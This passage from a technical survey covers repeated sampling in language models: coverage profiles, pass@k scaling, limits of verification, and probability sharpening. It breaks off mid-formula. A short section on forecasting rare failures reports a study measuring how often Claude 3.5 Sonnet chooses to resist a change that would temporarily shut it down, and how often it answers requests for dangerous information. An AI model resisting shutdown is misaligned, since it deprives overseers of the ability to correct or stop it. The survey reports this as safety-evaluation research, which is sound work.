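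The two models have nearly the same loss. The log-loss on a correct step is −log 0.98 = 0.0202 nats for one and −log 0.99 = 0.0101 nats for the other. They differ by about 0.01 nats per step. If each step takes ten tokens and nine of them are certain, the loss per token differs by only 0.001 nats.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of getting T steps right is

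(1 − ε)^T = e^(−λT), where λ = −log(1 − ε)

Here λ is the loss per step, so success falls exponentially with the total loss over the solution.

The same formula means that small improvements in per-step accuracy can have large effects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before success drops below a chosen rate. For a 50% success rate, the limit is about 34 steps at an accuracy of 0.98, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. A gain that is barely visible on a loss curve can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

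All of this assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a step accuracy of 0.999, and half are hard, with a step accuracy of 0.961. The average accuracy is still 0.98, and the average loss is almost unchanged at 0.0204 nats per step. But the model now solves 82% of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones. Overall, it solves 41% of the problems instead of 1.8%.

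A model can also notice a mistake and correct it, or make further mistakes because of it, as expected from exposure bias. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula only as a baseline. It cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which AI agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Hard tasks may explain part of this, since they cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

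*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It found that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. This can be worse than independent errors in one respect, because if runs on the same problems derail every time, drawing more samples helps little.

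### Events too rare to learn

Suppose one text in 10,000 on some subject uses a particular trick. A training set with 10,000 texts on that subject has a 37% chance of containing no example of the trick. If it contains none, the model has to invent the trick or work it out from related material.

Chen and colleagues, in *The Coverage Principle*, reduce this problem to a biased coin. The coin lands heads with a small probability p, and a model has to estimate p from n tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the share of heads among those tosses. If none of them landed heads, the model gives heads a probability of zero and will never produce it, however many samples are drawn.

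The forward KL is then infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to an outcome that sometimes occurs in the data. Yet if p is one in 10,000, the model leaves out only one toss in 10,000. This hardly matters to someone who wants typical tosses, but someone who needs heads can never get it from the model. The KL is infinite for both users, so we can't use it to distinguish their situations.

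### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that takes the number of samples into account. The *coverage profile* is the share of data outputs to which the model gives at least N times less probability than the data distribution does:

Cov_N(P||Q) = Pr[ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N ]

The prompt x comes from the usual mix of prompts and the output y from P. Lower values are better. If Cov_100 is 0.03, the model underweights 3% of the data by a factor of 100 or more, so finding those outputs would take at least 100 times as many samples from the model as from P.

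Taking logarithms turns the condition into log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] ≥ log N. The forward KL is the mean of this log ratio over the data, while the coverage profile gives the probability that the log ratio is at least log N, for each N. Two models can therefore have the same forward KL but differ greatly in how often the ratio is large.

For example, suppose each problem has exactly one solution in the data, and it is 200 steps long. Model A gets each step right with probability 0.98. Model B always solves 95% of the problems but gives the solution to each of the other 5% a probability of e^(−81). Both have a KL divergence of about 4 nats.

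| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cov_10 | 100% | 5% |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 5% |
| Correct with 1 sample | 1.8% | 95% |
| Correct within 300 samples | 99.5% | 95% |

Model A underweights every solution by a factor of about 57, but drawing 300 samples can make up for that. Model B is far better for a user who draws only one sample, but no practical number of samples will solve the last 5% of problems.

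Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well best-of-N can do with a perfect checker. Take any target distribution whose reward we would like to match. If the model underweights no more than half of the target's outputs by a factor of M, then best-of-N with

N ≥ 2M log(1/ε)

samples has an expected reward at most Cov_M + ε below the target's. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, 93 samples are enough.

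A converse also holds. For any model and any N, there is a right-or-wrong reward for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward that counts an output as correct only if the model underweights it by a factor of 2N or more. This is the worst case, and best-of-N will fall short by less on most real tasks.

### What the data have to contain

Suppose 10% of the answers in the data to each prompt are correct, and let the target T be the data distribution restricted to correct answers. T gives each correct answer ten times the probability that P does. Chen and colleagues' chain rule then gives

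Cov_N(T||Q) ≤ 10 × Cov_{N/10}(P||Q)

Correct answers are only a tenth of the data, so both the share and the factor can be ten times worse when measured against the correct answers alone. If the model underweights 0.5% of the data by a factor of 100 or more, it may underweight up to 5% of the correct answers by a factor of 1,000 or more. The share reaches 5% if all the underweighted outputs are correct.

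If only 0.1% of the answers in the data are correct, the multiplier is 1,000 instead of 10. For the same model, the upper bound on the share of correct answers it underweights is then 500%. A bound above 100% gives no assurance, because the model could underweight every correct answer and still have a small average error.

The theory therefore assumes that the data contain good answers at some minimum rate, and that the user's prompts resemble those in training. A model might still produce good answers that nobody wrote, although the coverage bounds do not guarantee this. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model could combine two facts known to different authors to answer a question that neither could.

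The profile can also underestimate a model, because it measures coverage of complete outputs and gives no weight to a right answer reached by an unusual derivation. Chen and colleagues note that when only the final answer matters, coverage of answers is enough, and it is never worse than coverage of whole outputs.

### Why a low KL promises so little

A low KL does guarantee some coverage. For N greater than e, Chen and colleagues show that

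Cov_N(P||Q) ≤ KL(P||Q) / log(N/e)

If the model underweights a share c of the data by a factor of N, those outputs add at least c log N to the KL. The outputs it overweights can reduce the KL by at most c. The KL is therefore at least c(log N − 1), so c is at most KL/(log N − 1) when log N > 1.

Now suppose the data distribution itself often succeeds at a task and we want best-of-N to come within ε of its success rate. The bound suggests a budget of roughly

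N ≈ exp(KL / ε)

KL here is for the complete output, so it usually grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 2 nats. With ε = 0.1, the budget is e^20, or about 500 million samples. A 500-token answer at the same rate has a KL of 10 nats, which raises the budget to e^100, or about 3 × 10^43 samples.

If these figures described real models, repeated sampling would be useless for long outputs. The bound is exact, up to small terms, for some pairs of distributions, so no better general bound can be derived from KL alone. But it is very loose for a model like B, whose KL comes almost entirely from a few outputs.

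### Coverage improves faster than cross-entropy

Chen and colleagues' main theorem bounds coverage without going through KL. It assumes that the family of possible models contains the true distribution and that training finds the model in the family with the highest likelihood on n examples. Write C(α) for the logarithm of the number of representative models needed so that every model in the family is within α of one of them, measured by the log-probability of any output. Then for N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

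Cov_N(P||Q) ≲ (1/log N) × [C(α)/n + α] + [C(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

The sign ≲ hides a constant factor, c is another constant, and α takes whatever value makes the first bracket smallest.

The first term shrinks as N grows, so the model is less likely to underweight an output by a factor of 1,000 than by a factor of 10. The second term counts models only at a very coarse resolution, log N, and covers events too rare to learn. Neither term includes output length as an explicit factor. The best comparable guarantee for KL that Chen and colleagues know of has an extra factor that can grow in proportion to length.

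The proof relies on the log-loss's heavy penalty for improbable outputs. Suppose a model underweights a sizeable share of the data by a factor of N. Some of those outputs will be in the training set, and each one puts the model's log-likelihood at least log N below that of the true distribution. Since the model family includes the true distribution, a model with such large losses cannot have the highest likelihood. The proof only has to rule out bad models, so it doesn't require estimating the KL divergence.

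In the simplest case, the coin, if n is well above 1/p, the model's estimate is very likely at least half the true p, and Cov_2 is zero. If n is smaller, the model may assign heads zero probability, but then heads make up at most about log(1/δ)/n of the data. Coverage is good in both cases, even though the expected KL is infinite.

The theorem is compatible with the 200-step example, which assumes a fixed error per step. Good coverage at N means that the total log ratio is below log N for nearly all data outputs, whatever their length. The errors per step must therefore be smaller in longer outputs or confined to a small share of the problems.

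Output length can still matter indirectly, because C(α) may grow with it. For a simplified family of language models, Chen and colleagues replace length with a measure of how much each token varies given the text before it. Most tokens in real text are almost determined by what precedes them, so a long output may need about as many training examples as a short one. If every token is uncertain, the number of training examples must be at least on the order of the output's length.

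Real training also does not find the exact maximum of the likelihood. In the simplified family, one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each example, can produce a model whose coverage worsens in proportion to length. Limiting the size of each adjustment removes this dependence on length.

To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through networks with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL grew in proportion to the number of layers, but Cov_16 ended at about the same level for all three. They had designed the task so that 94% of the networks were easy and 5% followed a rule too hard to learn, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that errors in real language models are concentrated in the same way.

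### When likelihood improves and coverage worsens

The theorem assumes that the model can fit the data. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a transformer a task whose data it could not fit. Each network had four valid paths, but the data showed only one. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of the networks, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. Telling the two kinds of network apart required a calculation that was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

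KL fell throughout the 50,000 training steps. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model moved probability from the rarer rule to the commoner one. The arithmetic for an idealised model that knows both rules but cannot tell which one applies shows why:

| Probability given to the common and the rare rule | KL | Cov_5 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
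| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

Likelihood training prefers the second row, and so does a user who draws one sample. A user who draws eight should stop training earlier.

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues instead select for coverage. Because coverage depends on the true distribution P(y | x), which is unknown, they run a tournament in which the checkpoints stand in for it. For each pair, they measure the share of held-out examples to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the one being scored. A checkpoint's score is its largest share against any other checkpoint, and they keep the checkpoint with the lowest score.

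With the two models in the table and N = 4, the second model gives the rare rule a fifth of the first model's probability, which is outside the factor of 4, so it scores 10%. The first model gives the common rule a little over half the second's probability, which is within the factor of 4, so it scores zero and wins. In the experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. The tournament's theoretical guarantee holds even if no candidate matches the data exactly, though the winner's coverage is only comparable to the best candidate's at a smaller N.

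Another option is to change the training. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) observe that the log-loss keeps falling as a model raises the probability of answers it can already produce easily. Their method records the loss on each example before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen the most from its recorded value.

They tested the method on OLMo-3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, pass@16 rose from 74.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.8% with the method, while pass@1 fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, pass@16 rose from 15.2% to 18.3% and pass@1 barely changed. On OMEGA-500, another set of mathematics problems, the method made no difference.

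*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) found a similar tradeoff with a loss designed for a fixed number of attempts. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, training for 64 attempts lowered pass@1 by 2.28 points and raised pass@64 by 7.80 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

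## What repeated sampling finds

The arguments so far imply that a trained model can be capable of correct answers that it rarely gives. Researchers can test this directly by drawing many samples for each problem and checking each sample.

### Checking and counting

Researchers have to test what an output does, because comparing it with a reference text is unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that working and broken Codex programs often had similar BLEU scores against the reference solution, so they ran every program against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Many mathematics benchmarks have only an answer key, which is a weaker check because it doesn't cover the reasoning.

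Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as the chance that k samples picked at random from the n drawn include a success. This estimate is right on average because any k of n independent samples are themselves k independent samples. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that pass@2 is 75%, and we draw two samples. We see zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The estimate is 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 75%. If we instead put the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)², we get 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 62.5%.

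The estimate works only up to k = n, so finding pass@10,000 requires drawing at least 10,000 samples per problem or extrapolating from fewer.

### From one sample to ten thousand

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), theorems to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). On the GitHub issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, the most they tried. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39.

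Newer models show the same pattern on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers 290 research-style mathematics problems. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, to test models that operate a computer by typing commands.

| Year | Model | Tasks | Solved with one attempt | Solved within many attempts |
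|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| 2024 | Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | FrontierMath | 29% | 46% (32) |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | FrontierMath | 27% | 49% (16) |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42.0% | 85.0% (32) |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 72.8% | 92.0% (32) |

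Gemma-2B and Pythia-160M are base models, so they give the cleanest evidence about likelihood training. The models from 2025 and 2026 were also trained with rewards, and their results show that a large gap between the success rates for one attempt and for many can remain after that training.

With 32 attempts, the small Qwen model beats a single attempt by the much larger GLM-5.2 on TBLite. On a harder set of terminal tasks, it falls slightly short, scoring 56.2% against GLM-5.2's 62.3%. Results can also differ sharply between similar tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 8% to 98% within 32 attempts when adding three-digit numbers in base 7. The same model never correctly multiplied base-7 numbers with seven or more digits.

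### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

log(pass@k) ≈ a k^b

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and gives 39% at 25 attempts. The curve fit some tasks less closely, most clearly the Lean proofs.

When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Under the formula, that share therefore falls slowly, as a power of k. On a single problem, however, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall on individual problems and traced the power law to the mix of problems.

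Suppose a model's success rate is 0.1 on half the problems in a benchmark, 0.01 on a quarter, 0.001 on an eighth, 0.0001 on a sixteenth and 0.00001 on the remaining sixteenth.

| Samples per problem | Chance that a problem with p = 0.01 is unsolved | Share of the whole benchmark unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

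From 10 samples on, each tenfold increase halves the unsolved share, because it solves one more group of problems, which makes up half of those left. The unsolved share therefore follows a power law with an exponent of about −0.30. This holds only while harder groups remain. Beyond about 100,000 samples, this benchmark has none, and the unsolved share falls exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of per-problem success rates p is proportional to p^(β−1) near zero, for some positive β, then −log(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−β) for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The exponent in a fitted curve therefore reflects how many very hard problems the benchmark contains for that model, not how quickly repeated attempts succeed on a particular problem.

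### Are the samples independent?

All of this assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, but *UpSkill* (2026) argues that answers to one prompt can be strongly correlated. It gives a rough correction in which k samples with correlation ρ count as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred samples would count as about nine, and no number of samples would count as more than ten.

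But samples drawn from a fixed prompt at fixed settings are independent by construction. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that a correlation can still appear when easy and hard problems are pooled. Suppose a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two attempts at a randomly chosen problem tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.64, because they share its difficulty. Applying the correction to the average success rate of 0.5 would put pass@100 at 66%, when it is actually above 99.99%.

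Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the two effects separately in a small Llama model that had answered 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The correlation due to differences in difficulty was 0.40, and the correlation remaining within a problem was about 0.0007. Because of the first correlation, testing a model on new problems improves an estimate of its average accuracy more than repeating old ones does, but this correlation doesn't limit how high pass@k can go.

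*UpSkill* is right about low temperatures, where a model may write nearly the same answer every time. The attempts are still independent, but if that answer is wrong, the probability p that any one attempt succeeds is close to zero, and more attempts will hardly help.

### Beyond the samples drawn

Extrapolating a pass@k curve is risky, even when the curve is smooth. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the counts from n samples per problem do not, in general, determine the benchmark's pass@k for any k above n, however many problems there are. For example, suppose n = 1 and half of all attempts succeed. The model may have a 50% chance of solving each problem, or it may always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. Pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second.

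Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' records to test how well 16 samples per problem could predict the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the highest share compatible with the 16-sample counts was more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to about 3%.

Forecasters therefore assume how success rates vary across problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and devote more of their samples to the hardest problems. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from fitted power laws. On GSM8K, though, Singh and Singh found that a beta forecast could understate the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, depending on how one estimates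 very low success rates.

Some problems may remain unsolved at any realistic number of samples. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced no correct program in 10,000 attempts for 87 of 140 problems. Its true success rate on any one of them could still be as high as about 0.0003 (at 95% confidence). Faulty checking may explain some of the failures, since Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. The only GSM8K problem on which the same model was never marked correct had a wrong answer in the key.

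Epoch AI's study of GPT-5 shows how easily such a limit can be misread. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. A hundred further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them, but Epoch AI noted that this could not show whether the model was unable to solve them or just unlikely to. For example, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

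In October 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that repeated runs of all the models it had tested by then would together solve less than 70% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so those errors may explain part of the apparent limit. On the revised version, the later model Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

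### Luck, recognition and the budget

A model can reach a correct final answer through incorrect reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, random guessing finds it within 10,000 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to GSM8K problems, and over 90% of them reasoned correctly. Of the 15 solutions to problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 were sound, one was flawed, and three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

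That is reassuring for answers that appear once in twenty attempts, but much less so for answers that appear once in a thousand. In the table, this doubt applies most to Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. The Lean proofs are much safer evidence, since a proof that passes the checker is correct however the model arrived at it. FrontierMath's answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, which are very hard to guess.

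Even when the samples include a correct answer, it still has to be identified. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting plateaus because, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. In their data, the 256 samples included a correct answer for 88% of problems, but the vote was right for only 45%.

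Stronger models are better at picking out successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave models 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at each TBLite task and asked them to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Random picks would succeed 42.0% of the time and perfect picks 85.0%. Qwen's own picks succeeded 54.2% of the time. GLM-5.2's succeeded 64.6% of the time, which is about half of the possible gain over random picking. On one task from the harder set, Qwen had succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that imperfect automatic checkers also limit the gains from resampling.

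Every model also contains every answer in a trivial sense. Softmax gives each token a probability above zero, so any text would eventually appear with unlimited samples, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10^94 attempts on average to write a particular 20-token function. A claim that a model "can" solve a problem is therefore informative only if it includes the number of samples, and preferably their price.

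### Rare outputs that nobody wants

The same arithmetic applies to bad outputs. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service that handles a million requests will produce about ten cases on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that small tests can create a false sense of security, and that plain repeated sampling requires too many samples to be a practical way to measure such low probabilities. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to predict problems by simulating realistic use before release. This approach also loses resolution when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

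Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to extrapolate from a small test. Pass@k at large budgets depends on the problems with the lowest success rates, but the risk of a rare failure depends mostly on the prompts with the highest failure rates. The method therefore estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled response did. It converts p into a score:

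ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Under extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds should grow linearly with log n once n is large. The team fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has p of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 0.01. With ten times as many prompts, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 3.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000, or p of about 0.05 and 0.13. A developer whose worst prompt among 1,000 failed 1% of the time should therefore expect the worst among 100,000 to fail about 13% of the time.

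In one test, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as different kinds of assistant. They measured how likely it was to choose the worse of two actions, such as resisting a change that would temporarily shut it down. They used at most 1,000 sets to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate test on requests for dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

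A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts were in the test. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, far short of the billions of requests that large services handle. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but people trying to cause a failure will change their prompts until one works.

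## Using the model's own probabilities to find better outputs

Repeated sampling turns up good outputs, but someone still has to recognise them, and many tasks have no test suite, proof checker or answer key. The probability that the model itself assigns to an output is always available as a score, and calculating it takes very little compute. If correct outputs are usually more probable than wrong ones, a program can use this score to search for them without any outside reward.

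### The most probable translation

Machine translation provided an early test of this idea. Translation programs of the 2010s mostly used *beam search*, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the n most probable at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, and nobody knew how often it did. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a program that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token to a text cannot raise its probability, so the program abandons a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far.

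Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find an English-to-German model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was empty, just an end token with no words. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

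Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among 5,000 acceptable translations. Each acceptable translation then has a probability of about 0.0002, so the empty one is about five times as probable as any of them. Ordinary sampling would still return an acceptable translation 99.9% of the time.

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but many were still only 30% to 50% of its length. Dividing the log-probability of translations by their length produced translations of about the right length, but exact search still scored no better than beam search. A larger model produced empty translations less often, for 25.8% of the sentences.

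### Text that is too predictable

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is usually dull rather than empty. In 2022, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* proposed an explanation based on information theory, where the information in a text y is −log Q(y). Text with far more information than usual is hard to follow, and text with far less contains nothing new for the reader. Good text should therefore have an information content close to the model's entropy, which is the average information content of its random samples.

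To test this, the researchers asked people to rate stories by human authors and stories generated by a fine-tuned GPT-2 with several decoding methods. The information content of the human stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated stories tended to have much less information, which means they were too probable under the model. This is good evidence against searching for the most probable story, but it doesn't help much in choosing among samples, because most random samples, including bad ones, are already close to the entropy.

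Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, extended the argument to models trained on human preferences. In the ideal case, such a model q is related to the original model p and the reward r by

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where β sets how strongly training holds q close to p, and Z is a constant. In a large collection of samples from q, the average of log q is almost certain to be close to a fixed value. The average of log p plus the average of r/β must then be nearly constant too, so one can rise only if the other falls. With β = 0.1, a collection whose average reward is higher by 0.5 has an average log-probability under the original model that is lower by about 5 nats. Tan and colleagues observed this tradeoff in openly available models and found that decoding settings move the output along it.

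These results concern translations, stories and chat, where many different texts are acceptable. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, which changes how useful probability is.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, introduced the term *sharpening* for any process that moves probability towards outputs that the model itself scores highly. The simplest score is the output's log-probability. Sharpening can't add information to a model, but it can help because computing the probability of a given answer is easy, while finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for long outputs. A model may therefore rank a correct answer first and still rarely produce it.

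Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-mini were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. The empty-output problem is milder with this method because it only compares answers the model has sampled. An output with a probability of 0.001 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 samples.

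A smoother way to sharpen is the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

Q_α(y | x) = Q(y | x)^α / Σ Q(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. At α = 1 the distribution is unchanged. As α grows, it concentrates on the most probable output, which is what exact search returns.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one question a probability of 0.30 and each of seven wrong answers 0.10. Raising these probabilities to the power α = 4 gives the correct answer a weight of 0.30⁴ = 0.0081 and each wrong answer 0.0001, so the correct answer's probability rises to 0.0081/0.0088, or 92%. On another question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.20, one wrong answer has 0.30 and five others have 0.10 each. With the same α, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.0016/0.0102,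 or about 16%, while the leading wrong answer's rises to 79%.

| Probability of the correct answer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is the most probable | 30% | 56% | 79% | 92% |
| A wrong answer is the most probable | 20% | 22% | 20% | 16% |

On the second question, a little sharpening helps slightly because it takes probability from the five least likely answers faster than it adds it to the leading wrong answer, but more sharpening makes the results worse.

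### When probability and correctness agree

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact condition for sharpening to help. If R(α) is the expected reward under the power distribution, then

dR/dα = Cov(reward, log Q)

where the covariance is over outputs drawn from Q_α. A small increase in α raises the expected reward if the better outputs are, on the whole, also the more probable ones. For a question with a single correct output, this means that the output must have a higher log-probability than the average sample. The average rises as the distribution sharpens, and on the second question it overtakes the correct answer just before α = 2.

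As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. The log-probability of its outputs rose, but its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at zero. They also replaced correctness with artificial rewards that correlated with log-probability to different degrees, and the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance between reward and log-probability.

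Probability can agree with correctness even when no author in the training data is very good. Zhang and colleagues prove this for authors who are each reliable on a different part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere. Suppose ten authors each know the best move in a different tenth of chess positions and otherwise pick at random from 20 moves. Each is right 14.5% of the time. In their combined data, the best move in any position has a probability of 0.145 and each of the other 19 has 0.045. Always choosing the most probable move would be right every time, and sharpening with α = 4 would be right 85% of the time.

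In Zhang and colleagues' chess experiments, a low temperature helped mostly by greatly improving play in a small share of positions. Models trained on weaker players outperformed those players, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The researchers link this to a lack of diversity in the data.

### Why a low temperature is different

For a single move or token, sampling from the power distribution is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/α. For longer outputs the two differ, because temperature rescales the probabilities at each step regardless of what comes later.

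Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to the same ending. Opening B has a probability of 0.60 and leads to one of three equally likely endings, so each complete answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.20.

| Complete answer | Original model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only ending | 40% | 16% | 84% |
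| B and any one of its endings | 20% each | 28% each | 5% each |

At the first step, B has probability 0.60 and A has 0.40, so lowering the temperature makes B even more likely. The power distribution is based on the probabilities of complete answers, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable answer.

Tomihari and Sato derive the size of this difference. If an opening has m equally probable continuations, the power distribution lowers its odds by a factor of m^(α−1) compared with low-temperature sampling, which is 3³ = 27 in the example. For unequal continuations, a form of entropy replaces log m. The correction therefore depends on everything that might follow the current token, so no adjustment based on the next token's probabilities alone can reproduce it.

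The correction matters most for reasoning when a high-probability early step is wrong. After such a step, the model often spreads its probability over many poor continuations, which reduces the weight the power distribution gives that step.

### Sampling by repeated rewriting

The sum in the power distribution covers far too many outputs to compute. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. Their program starts with a draft y, picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new draft y′ with probability

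min{1, [Q(y′)^α q(y | y′)] / [Q(y)^α q(y′ | y)]}

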